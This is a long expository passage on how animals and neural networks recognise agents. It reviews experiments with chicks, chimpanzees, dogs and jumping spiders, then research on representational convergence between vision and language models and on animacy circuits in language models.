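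Beliefs about agents that nobody can see depend more on what people learn. Fields cites evidence that adults in several cultures explain the same event by both natural causes and supernatural agents, and that adults give supernatural explanations more readily than children do. This age difference is evidence against the view that such explanations come only from an infant habit that education gradually corrects. The religious form of the tendency also depends on a person's religious experience. Cultures can therefore lead people to believe in spirits, ancestors or gods without changing how they recognise a person reaching for a cup as an agent.

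The part of the concept of an agent that all people most likely share is the expectation that some things will keep taking an efficient route to an outcome when the obstacles change. Infants have this expectation before they can speak, and they apply it even to shapes with no face or limbs. The finding has held up in repeated tests, although mostly with Western infants. People also seem to agree widely that humans and other animals are the central examples of agents. There is much less reason to expect agreement about whether an agent must have beliefs, which children seem to add later, or about whether stones, spirits and machines are agents, where language and upbringing have more influence. Since all of these observers are human, even the shared expectation might be specific to our species.

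## What other animals treat as an agent

Studies of other animals can test whether recognising agents is specific to humans, but only if they show what the animals are responding to. An animal that reacts to a moving shape may expect it to pursue a goal, or may just be attracted to things that look alive. Newly hatched chicks are useful subjects because they can walk within hours, whereas human babies have watched people for months before they can crawl. Researchers hatch the eggs in darkness, so the first moving thing a chick sees is the one in the experiment.

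### Chicks that have never seen anything move

Chicks become attached to one of the first conspicuous objects they see, a process called imprinting. On a farm that object is usually the mother hen, but a chick has to choose it before learning what hens look like. Experimenters typically study what guides the choice by putting a chick between two screens and timing how long it stays near each.

Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, found that chicks preferred an object that moved by itself to one that moved because something had hit it. Rosa Salva, Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2016), in *Spontaneous preference for visual cues of animacy in naïve domestic chicks*, showed chicks two red blobs, one moving at a constant speed and one that suddenly sped up and then slowed down again. The chicks preferred the second,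 but not when the researchers hid the moments at which its speed changed, so the change itself must have attracted them. Elisabetta Versace and her colleagues found that this preference weakens two days after hatching, according to Medical Xpress' *Natural preferences behind early social interactions in newborns are timed* (2019).

Few lifeless things keep rising by themselves, so upward movement is another possible sign of life. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) gave 55 chicks a choice between a circle that accelerated upwards and one that accelerated downwards. The typical chick spent 60.5% of its choosing time near the rising circle, where 50% would mean no preference (p = 0.014). When the circles moved at constant speed, the figure for another 51 chicks was 63.2% (p = 0.044). These modest preferences did not come from fear of the falling circle, because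 31 other chicks readily approached it when the other screen was blank.

The largest of these experiments used biological motion, the pattern that a walking body makes. This pattern can be shown with only dots of light at a walker's joints. The wrist and elbow dots stay the same distance apart, while the distance between the wrist and knee dots changes. People recognise a walker from the dots alone. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks, each on one pair of 13-dot displays. Chicks preferred a walking hen to dots that moved at random and to a rigid hen shape that rotated. But they liked a walking cat, a potential predator, as much as the hen. They also showed no preference between the hen and a scrambled version, in which each dot moved the same way but started from a different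 position. The chicks seem to be drawn to the movement of jointed bodies in general.

Results for other cues have been less consistent. Most animals travel along the line of their own bodies, and *Visually-naïve chicks prefer agents that move as if constrained* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues) found that chicks prefer shapes that do the same. The effects were small, between 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations. Most animals also keep the same end in front, so the researchers expected chicks to prefer a shape that did this to one that sometimes travelled backwards. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 chicks and found that males had no preference, while females spent about 63% of their time near the shape that switched ends. With a further 100 chicks included, the females' preference for the switching shape was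 0.28 standard deviations and the males' was zero.

A second prediction failed by a wider margin. Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*, animated three small discs that gathered round a larger one whenever it moved, like chicks returning to a hen. Of 46 chicks, 35 went first to a version in which the small discs' movements were unrelated to the large one's. Further experiments traced the preference to unpredictable timing. The researchers suggest that the gathering may have been too regular to look alive, or so easy to understand that the chicks turned to the other display. Either explanation could be right, but both came after the result. If approaching either the more or the less lifelike display can count as recognising life, a preference shows little more than that chicks can tell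 the two apart.

### Why approaching a shape is not attributing a goal

Even the clear preferences concern animacy rather than goals. These displays give a chick no outcome to predict, because the rising circle isn't moving toward anything the chick can see and the hen made of dots walks on the spot. A wind-up toy car would probably attract a chick too. Researchers could test whether chicks recognise goals by giving them the barrier test that psychologists have used with infants.

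In *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions* (De Roni, Geraci and colleagues, 2023), chicks spent 90 minutes watching one square repeatedly push another that approached it, and then chose between the two. The planned analysis found no clear preference. A preference for the pushed square appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the chicks' tendency to favour one side of the arena. Even a firm preference would have been hard to interpret, because the squares differed in how they moved as well as in their roles.

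### Chimpanzees and the monkeys that took their prey

Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, asked which features make chimpanzees treat an unfamiliar thing as an agent. Six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo played a touchscreen game in which they steered an invisible player through a virtual landscape by touching where they wanted it to go. When the player bumped into a virtual pig or boar, the animal fell over and the chimpanzee received fruit.

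In the test trials, a competitor always got the prey first. The competitors were a capuchin monkey, a rhesus macaque, a blue cube and a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape could move, and the other two stayed still. A moving competitor started nearer the prey than the player and set off when the player did. A still competitor stood beside the prey, which fell over untouched after five seconds. Each chimpanzee was scheduled for 240 test trials, mixed with 240 easier trials in which the competitor ignored the prey and the chimpanzee could win.

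The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee aimed an emotional response at the competitor, such as vocalising, spitting or jumping. In 84% of the trials with a response, the chimpanzee banged on the competitor's image.

| Comparison | Group result | Chimpanzees in which the difference was reliable on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys against shapes | More responses to monkeys (p = 0.004) | 5 of 6 |
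| Moving against still competitors | Not significant (p = 0.06) | 2 of 6 |

Frustration at losing cannot be the whole explanation, since the chimpanzees also lost to the cube and the pyramid. In the easier trials, they responded to the monkeys 24 times and to the shapes only twice, sometimes going over to bang on a monkey before collecting the prey.

The result for movement is less clear than the paper's title suggests. A p-value of 0.06 from six animals does not show that movement makes no difference. But trials with a moving competitor lasted 30 seconds and trials with a still one lasted 20, so the chimpanzees had more time to respond to the moving competitor, which could explain part of the trend.

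The comparison between monkeys and shapes has its own problems. The moving monkeys walked on their limbs while the moving shapes glided, so the chimpanzees may have been responding to biological motion as well as to bodies. Even the "still" monkeys bobbed their heads. Rapport Munro and colleagues suggest making the shapes hop or the monkeys glide. The same six chimpanzees had also lost virtual prey to a virtual elephant and gorilla in an earlier game. The researchers doubt that the chimpanzees had merely come to associate the monkeys with losing, because the responses began early, in the first session for three of the six. But the earlier game could have made them quicker to form that association.

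The biggest limitation for the question of agency is that every competitor followed a fixed, straight path. None went round an obstacle, changed its target or reacted to the chimpanzee, except by starting when the chimpanzee started. The chimpanzees never saw the flexible pursuit that distinguishes an agent from a device, so the movement gave them little reason to think a shape wanted anything. The experiment shows that chimpanzees react socially to things that look like animals, but not how they would react to a cube that behaved like an agent.

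### Apes that predict where a hand will go

*Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions* (Kano and Call, 2014) tested goals more directly. In the experiment, 22 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films of a human hand grasping one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, as in Woodward's experiment with infants, and the hand reached out but stopped halfway between them. An eye tracker showed that the apes looked ahead to the object the hand had grasped before, not to its old location. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, the apes made no prediction.

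Looking to the object rather than the place counts as goal attribution in the sense used for infants. The apes' different responses to the hand and the claw are harder to explain. The researchers raised the possibility that apes are more familiar with hands, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Apes Share Our Ability to Predict Goal-Oriented Actions*. Zoo apes have watched human hands pick up food for years. Rapport Munro and colleagues add that the claw's arm extended out of the picture, so the apes may have thought something else was moving it.

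Chimpanzees can also interpret the same movement in two ways. In an experiment described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, a person who had been handing out food stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. Chimpanzees usually rushed to that bucket ahead of the person. If a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, they stayed where they were for longer, presumably because they thought the person was going to fetch the walkie-talkie. The person moved identically in both cases, so a rule based on movement alone could not produce the difference, although a rule that also included the noise could.

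These results concern people, and the evidence that apes attribute goals to unfamiliar shapes is much thinner. Rapport Munro and colleagues mention that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in false-belief tests anticipated what a human actor would do, but not what coloured shapes would do. They also mention an experiment in which bonobos preferred shapes that had hindered another shape to shapes that had helped it. Those shapes had some animal features as well as behaving like agents. If the finding is right, bonobos can tell two unfamiliar characters apart by how each treats a third, which is more than the chimpanzee game required. Preference is a poor measure of agreement, though, because two observers could recognise the same helper and hinderer but prefer different ones.

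### Dogs, toy cars and jumping spiders

A chase involves a goal, because the chaser changes course to catch what it is following. In *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs*, Abdai, Baño Terencio and Miklósi (2017) had 24 dogs watch remote-controlled cars. In one showing, a car chased another around some upturned pots and cut corners to catch up. In the other, two cars drove about independently, with about as many accelerations and sharp turns as in the chase. The researchers then left one car from each showing standing still with a tennis ball attached. At any given moment, a dog was about 4.4 times as likely to make its first approach to the car from the chase as to the other.

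The dogs had looked equally long at the two showings, and the cars did nothing during the test, so the dogs never had to predict where a chaser would go. Abdai and colleagues conclude only that the dogs may have seen the chasing cars as animate. Dogs also play chasing games with balls, which may be enough to explain the choice. Later results from Abdai's group are inconsistent. Lemaire and colleagues report that dogs sometimes paid more attention to independent movement, and that the most recent study found no clear difference. Squirrel monkeys can learn to pick out a chase, and some distinguished it from other closely coordinated movements. Pigeons managed only a limited version of the task.

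Mammals and birds are all vertebrates, but jumping spiders are much more distant relatives. They have four pairs of eyes and hunt by sight. When the side-facing eyes detect movement, the spider turns its whole body to inspect the target with its sharp front pair. In *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders*, De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021) held each spider in place above a floating ball, which rolled when the spider tried to turn. Sixty spiders saw pairs of displays of moving dots.

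The spiders distinguished a walking spider from random dots, turning more often towards the random dots. They also turned more often towards the random dots when the walking spider was scrambled, and had no preference between the scrambled and unscrambled versions. The researchers had expected them to prefer the walking spider to the random dots, and proposed that the side eyes had already identified the walking spider, so the random dots were what needed a closer look.

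They tested this idea by painting over some of the eyes. *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception* reports that spiders turned towards the biological display when only one pair of side-facing eyes, the anterior lateral pair, was uncovered. With only the rear pair uncovered, they had no preference. The researchers think that a simple filter behind the anterior lateral eyes responds to coordinated local movement but not to random dots. They suggest that, when both pairs are uncovered, spiders turn to inspect whatever the rear eyes detect and the filter does not respond to. This explanation is better supported than the ones for the chicks, because the surprising preference led to a new experiment that could have contradicted it.

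A filter of this kind doesn't need a concept of life, let alone of goals. *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024) makes the same point about "life detectors" in general, which may respond only to the perceptual signs of animals. The review also describes spiders that hunt virtual caterpillars. When a black spot marked the leading end, the spiders nearly always struck the spot. When it marked the trailing end, they struck either end equally often, and about half of them first looked back and forth between the two. They seem to have a useful expectation about bodies, that the head goes first.

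### Inherited or evolved separately

Two species may respond to the same cue because they inherited the response from a common ancestor, because they evolved it independently, or because individuals in each species learned it. Testing chicks hatched in the dark rules out learning from sight, which testing adult apes and dogs cannot do. To tell inheritance from independent evolution, researchers need the species' family tree.

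| Compared with humans | Last common ancestor | What agrees | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Several million years ago | Predicting which object a hand will take; treating animal-like bodies as special | Inheritance, or similar experience |
| Chick | More than 300 million years ago | Attraction to self-starting movement, changes of speed and biological motion | Inheritance, though separate origins are possible |
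| Jumping spider | More than 500 million years ago | Distinguishing biological motion from random movement | Independent evolution |

Rapport Munro and colleagues suggest that humans and chimpanzees inherited the habit of identifying agents by their bodies. They propose testing bonobos next, then gorillas and orangutans. If all the great apes shared the habit, a single origin in their common ancestor would be a simpler explanation than several separate origins. That would indicate when the habit arose, but because the apes are related, it could not show that unrelated observers would develop it too.

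A preference shared by chicks and humans could have evolved once, before their lines separated, or twice, afterwards. Other species help to decide between these possibilities only if they are in the right place on the evolutionary tree. Tortoise hatchlings also prefer to look at face-like patterns, but tortoises are closer to birds than to mammals, so the preference could have arisen once in the ancestors of tortoises and birds and again in ours. Fish are more informative because their line branched off before mammals and reptiles separated. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reports that several species of fish can distinguish biological motion from other movement. If fish, chicks and babies all prefer biological motion without experience, inheritance would explain this with one origin, while independent evolution would require three. Lemaire and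 Vallortigara think that these preferences probably come from common vertebrate ancestors. Evidence from fish that had never seen another fish would strengthen the case, since cats and pigeons can learn to make the same distinction through training.

The spiders are the best candidates for having independently evolved a way of detecting walking. De Agrò and colleagues point out that sharp vision probably evolved separately in vertebrates and arthropods. The last common ancestor of the two groups probably had no jointed legs, nor did the animals around it, so it would have had no walking to detect. Both groups may still have evolved their detectors from an older mechanism for processing movement, which De Agrò and colleagues do not rule out. If the detectors did evolve separately, the likely cause is the physical fact that stiff limbs joined at hinges keep some points a fixed distance apart,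 whether the limbs belong to a hen, a cat or a spider.

This is the kind of convergence the crab analogy requires, but spiders and vertebrates converged on a feature of bodies that doesn't reliably indicate agency. An octopus pursues prey without stiff limbs and a chess program has no body, while a puppet has jointed limbs but no goals.

### Shared cues or a shared category

In nature, legs, faces, self-starting movement and the pursuit of goals usually occur together. An animal could represent one hidden property that explains why, or it could have a separate useful response to each. Chicks approach large shapes that move in the direction of the shape's long axis, but Rosa-Salva and colleagues note that chicks prefer to peck at insect-like shapes that move sideways. The direction of movement relative to the body therefore has opposite effects on their choice of companion and food. This is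 compatible with a general category of living things, but two unconnected responses would explain it equally well.

An animal with a general category of agent should be able to recognise an agent from one cue and then expect it to behave like an agent in other ways. Suppose one plain box answers a chimpanzee's calls, and another makes the same sounds at random. Both boxes then go round a barrier to reach some fruit, and the experimenter removes the barrier. A chimpanzee with the category should expect more strongly that the first box will now go straight to the fruit. If the chimpanzee has only separate responses to separate cues, it should make no difference whether the box answered its calls. According to Rapport Munro and colleagues, researchers have yet to find out whether chimpanzees recognise agents by their control over their own actions. A simpler first test would use a box that takes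 the short route when it can and a detour when it must.

Present evidence suggests that distantly related species respond to a shared set of cues that usually accompany agents. Great apes, like humans, also expect a person to keep pursuing an object when its position changes. It is uncertain whether they would expect the same of a faceless shape, as human infants do. The best evidence about recognising goals therefore comes from our closest relatives, which may have inherited the ability from the same ancestor as we did. The spiders probably evolved their detector independently, but they provide evidence only about recognising moving bodies. A crow that passed the barrier test with a plain box would be more informative than another ape that did, because the lineage of crows and chicks separated from ours long before that of other apes.

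## Whether trained networks converge on similar representations in general

Unlike humans and apes, neural networks of different designs could not have inherited a shared way of recognising agents from a common ancestor. Most research on them so far is about the more general question of whether trained networks come to organise information in similar ways.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

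A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which serve as the input's coordinates in a space. The individual numbers mean different things in different networks, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together, rather than the numbers themselves.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough learner might infer those events from either.

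Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks arranged pictures more similarly to one another. They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision network's arrangement of the pictures.

Their explanation resembles the argument that limited predictors will settle on goals. They argue that few representations work for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find a good one, and that training favours simple solutions. They accept that a system with a single narrow task, such as keeping a car in its lane, may do well with a shortcut that no other system shares.

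They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, and that a network learns to place two things close together if they occur together more often than chance. The similarity of a and b is then, up to a constant:

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Replacing each picture with its caption changes none of these probabilities, so a network that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions learn the same similarities. The proof does not cover real networks, because real captions leave out most of what is in a picture and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations become more alike but rejects the Platonic interpretation, arguing that the probability distribution behind events is not itself a representation, so representations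 cannot be converging to it.

### Two ways to measure similarity

Huh and colleagues mainly used neighbour overlap. For each item i, the researcher finds the k items that network A places nearest to it, N_A(i), and the k items that network B places nearest, N_B(i). The score is the average proportion that the two sets share:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose that a vision network and a language network each arrange five items along a single line, at these positions:

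| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Language network | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

With k = 2, each animal's nearest neighbours are the other two animals in both networks, so the dog, cat and horse each score 1. The car's neighbours are the lorry and the horse in the vision network, but the lorry and the dog in the language network, so it scores 0.5. The lorry also scores 0.5, and the average is 0.8.

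The other common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Each network's positions give a table of how similar every pair of items is, after the average position has been subtracted. If K and L are the two tables, then:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The result is 1 if the tables are identical apart from an overall change of scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. For items on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.67 here.

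CKA depends on all the distances between items, and the largest dominate it, so it can change while the neighbour overlap stays the same. If the language network placed both vehicles 100 units further from the animals, every item would keep the same neighbours and the overlap would still be 0.8. But CKA would rise to 0.89, because the gap between animals and vehicles would outweigh the difference in how the two networks order the animals.

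Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown only a weak trend, and partly because the exact similarity a network assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), the best match between a vision network and a language model scored only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the shortfall from 1 was noise or real disagreement.

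### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that unrelated networks score above zero by chance. If network B's neighbours are unrelated to network A's, each has a k in n − 1 chance of being among A's, where n is the number of items. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1). That is 0.5 in the example with five items, so a score of 0.8 is only 0.3 above chance. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the expected overlap is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is well above chance.

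The chance level of CKA grows with d/n, where d is the network's width (how many numbers it uses for each item) and n is the number of items. For two networks that produce random noise, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real activity is less spread out than noise and has a lower chance level, but wider networks can still score higher without being any more alike.

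Depth causes a second problem. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, and either width or depth could make similarity appear to increase with size.

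Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random one. They recalculate the score for every pair of layers, keep the highest, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is then:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4.

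Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more able, their representations grew more similar to those of vision models in which items were near each other, but not in how near they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

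Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They propose that a network represents an item roughly as a sum of its attributes, so its representation of a dog picture adds together a part for fur, a part for legs and so on. Items that share many attributes end up near each other in any good network, but networks can weight the same attribute differently, which changes the distances. They also doubt that calculations about random noise explain why wider networks look more alike, since real activity is highly structured. The shuffling correction avoids most of this objection because it uses the networks' actual activity.

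### Larger test sets

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested what happens with millions of pictures, where closer matches are available. A vision network's nearest neighbour can then be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's can be a caption about the same model of car, so the two can have different but sensible neighbours.

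| Pictures and captions | Overlap with k = 10 | Overlap with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Even 0.008 is far above the chance level of less than one in a million. But two networks that arranged the items identically would agree on even the finest details. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models came much closer to full agreement, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets. When Koepke and colleagues instead let k grow to 1% of the items, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently.

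Poor captions explain only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer descriptions of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. Agreement improved until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between vision networks on a measure that compares the order of all the distances, and 83–92% on CKA, which mostly reflects broad differences.

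The tendency of more capable language models to match vision networks more closely has also weakened. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, newer models that did better on reasoning and general knowledge were not a closer match. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to predicting text.

### Whether global convergence has been ruled out

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that the two networks' trees shared.

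Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with model size, even after the shuffling correction. You et al. then gave less credit to a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 1% difference in length cut the credit to about 0.37, and only about 6% of the original agreement remained, for both neighbours and trees. A large fall is unsurprising under such a severe requirement. More importantly, stricter requirements also flattened the rise with model size. You et al. conclude that the contrast is more between relationships and distances than between local and global structure.

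Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions because some use stronger criteria than others. If two networks agree on every distance, they must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours. The reverse does not hold, since squaring every distance in one network would leave all the neighbours unchanged but could lower CKA. The original hypothesis predicts agreement by the strongest criterion, but its main evidence comes from one of the weakest.

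They also question whether tree overlap is separate evidence, because every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. On the pairs they tested, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but showed no clear trend with size.

Shi and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the results on large test sets. When the number of items grows and k stays at 10, the test compares the networks at shorter distances, so a fall in the score partly reflects a change in what the test measures. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that agreement is coarse, since a test at shorter distances examines finer detail.

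Their strongest challenge is to the claim that the trend in CKA disappears. The shuffling correction uses the best score across all pairs of layers, but sets its threshold from the pair with the highest chance level, which may be a different pair. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.50, but another pair of layers has a high chance level, which raises the threshold to 0.35. Its corrected score is 0.23, so the larger model appears less similar even though its best match is better.

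Shi and colleagues measured the trend with size in four families of language models, where 1 means that similarity always rises with size and −1 means that it always falls:

| Family | Trend in CKA before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the middle or last layer in advance instead of searching for the best, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Under their explanation, correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the best should have preserved the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend still reversed. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, which is too few for a reliable trend.

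Even neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large values before comparing networks. Shi and colleagues found that without this step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The best-supported finding is therefore that vision and language models share broad groupings well above chance. It is much less certain that they become more alike as they improve, or that they are approaching a single arrangement.

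### Networks that have learned nothing

Networks can have similar representations without having learned the same thing. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and compared the results with those from untrained versions with random weights.

| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

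The untrained models were more alike by both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less alike as each develops its own way of solving problems. All 14 models were transformers, the standard design for language models, so they process text in much the same sequence of steps. Two problems with similar wording will probably produce similar activity in any network of this kind, whatever its weights.

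The CKA figures are hard to interpret because the chance level could be high: the models represent each problem with more than a thousand numbers, and there were only 800 problems. But chance would give a neighbour overlap of only 0.006, so chance cannot explain the second row. Shared architecture thus creates the same difficulty for networks as shared ancestry does for animals. Before treating the similarity of two trained networks as evidence that they discovered something about the world, a researcher needs to know how similar they were before training.

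The result applies less directly to comparisons between pictures and captions. An untrained vision network and an untrained language model receive different inputs, so there is little reason to expect them to group those inputs in the same way. A separate problem is that trained vision and language models may resemble each other because their training data both came from the internet.

Training can also make networks more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. Each predictor had the same design but received its pictures through a different vision network. Predictors that used transformer-based vision networks generally grew more alike during training, while one that used ResNet, an older design, remained different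 from the others. This again suggests that architecture matters, but the ResNet version was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, so it may have remained different because it had learned less about the environments.

### From similar networks to a shared concept

Two networks could be very similar overall and still not share the concept of an agent. Suppose two networks represent 32 pictures, eight each of animals, robots, plants and stones. Half of each kind are indoors and half outdoors. The animals and robots pursue goals, and the animals and plants are alive.

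Both networks represent a picture by its attributes, as Bangachev and colleagues propose, but they weight the attributes differently. Network A gives a weight of 3 to pursuing goals and 1 to being alive, and Network B reverses these weights. Both give 6 to being outdoors. Pictures of the same kind in the same setting differ only slightly, and they differ in the same ways in both networks.

With k = 3, every picture has the same neighbours in both networks, namely the other three pictures of the same kind in the same setting. The overlap is a perfect 1, where chance would give about 0.1. CKA is also high:

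CKA = (9×1 + 1×9 + 36×36) / (9² + 1² + 36²) = 1,314 / 1,378 ≈ 0.95

Now suppose that someone labels the animals as agents and the stones as non-agents, and each network classifies every other picture by whether it is closer to the animals or the stones. In network A, a robot is 1 unit from an animal in the same setting and 3 units from a stone, so the network classifies it as an agent. In network B those distances are reversed, so the network classifies the robot as a non-agent.

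| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | agent | agent |
| Robots | agent | not an agent |
| Plants | not an agent | agent |
| Stones | not an agent | not an agent |

Network A has learned to separate things that pursue goals from things that do not, and network B has learned to separate living things from lifeless ones. They agree on all the easy cases but none of the hard ones. CKA is high only because both networks give so much weight to the setting. It would be 0.22 if all the pictures had the same setting. A wider neighbourhood would also reveal a difference, since the overlap with k = 7 is only 3/7, but a researcher could not tell from the overlap that the disagreement was about agents.

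Hard cases are also rare in ordinary collections of pictures. If two networks agreed on all the neighbours of 960 pictures and on none of the neighbours of 40 pictures of robots, chess programs and thermostats, their average overlap would still be 0.96.

A low score is equally inconclusive. Two networks could both separate agents from everything else but have few close neighbours in common, because one arranges the agents by size and the other by colour. The small overlap in the largest test sets therefore does not show that vision and language models lack a common concept of an agent.

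Finding a pattern of activity that responds to agents would not be enough to show that a network represents agents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state usually occurs when there is a dog, but also when there is a horse in bad light, it could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. Correlation alone cannot show which. Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. The same problem arises for a pattern that separates people and dogs from rocks. Researchers would have to test the network on hard cases, and also change the pattern to see whether the network's predictions about what the person, dog or rock will do next change too.

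## Whether trained networks represent agents and goals

Researchers can decode information about agents from a network if a simple classifier can identify, from the network's internal activity alone, whether a scene contains an agent or what the agent wants. The network uses that information if changing the activity changes its predictions accordingly. This use generalises if the predictions are also correct for agents unlike those in the training data.

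Decoding is the easiest of these to show, but it is the weakest evidence that a network has a concept. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences. Its internal states for animate and inanimate nouns formed separate clusters, but the clusters alone do not show whether its predictions depended on that distinction.

### Verbs that call for a person

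In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for evidence that language models use their representations of animacy. They gave the models pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in the verb. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for an inanimate cause, such as a storm.

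A language model gives every possible next word a score. Punzo and colleagues averaged the scores of more than 400 nouns for people and subtracted the average for a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. A model passed a pair if the result was positive after the pair's first verb and negative after its second. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B on 9,532 pairs. Each model passed between 45% and 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. The rest of the study covers only the pairs that a model passed, so it cannot explain the failures.

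The components of a language model pass their results to later components through many connections. A circuit is a set of connections that together produce a certain behaviour. To find one, the researchers recorded the activity on each connection while the model processed "inspected". They then ran the model on "flooded", but replaced the activity on some connections with what they had recorded. If the model now favoured people, those connections must carry the difference between the verbs. Testing every combination would take too long, so they ranked the connections using an approximation and tested the highest-ranked ones directly.

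They measured success by how much of the original difference the replacement restored:

restored share = (score after replacement − "flooded" score) / ("inspected" score − "flooded" score)

If the preference for people is 2 after "inspected" and −2 after "flooded", and the replacement raises the second figure to 1.4, it has restored 3.4 of the 4-point difference, or 85%. Qwen reached 85% with 1.74% of its connections, and the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing. When Punzo and colleagues disabled just the 20 highest-ranked connections, every model lost over 90% of the effect. This is strong evidence that the models use these connections to choose between people and inanimate causes.

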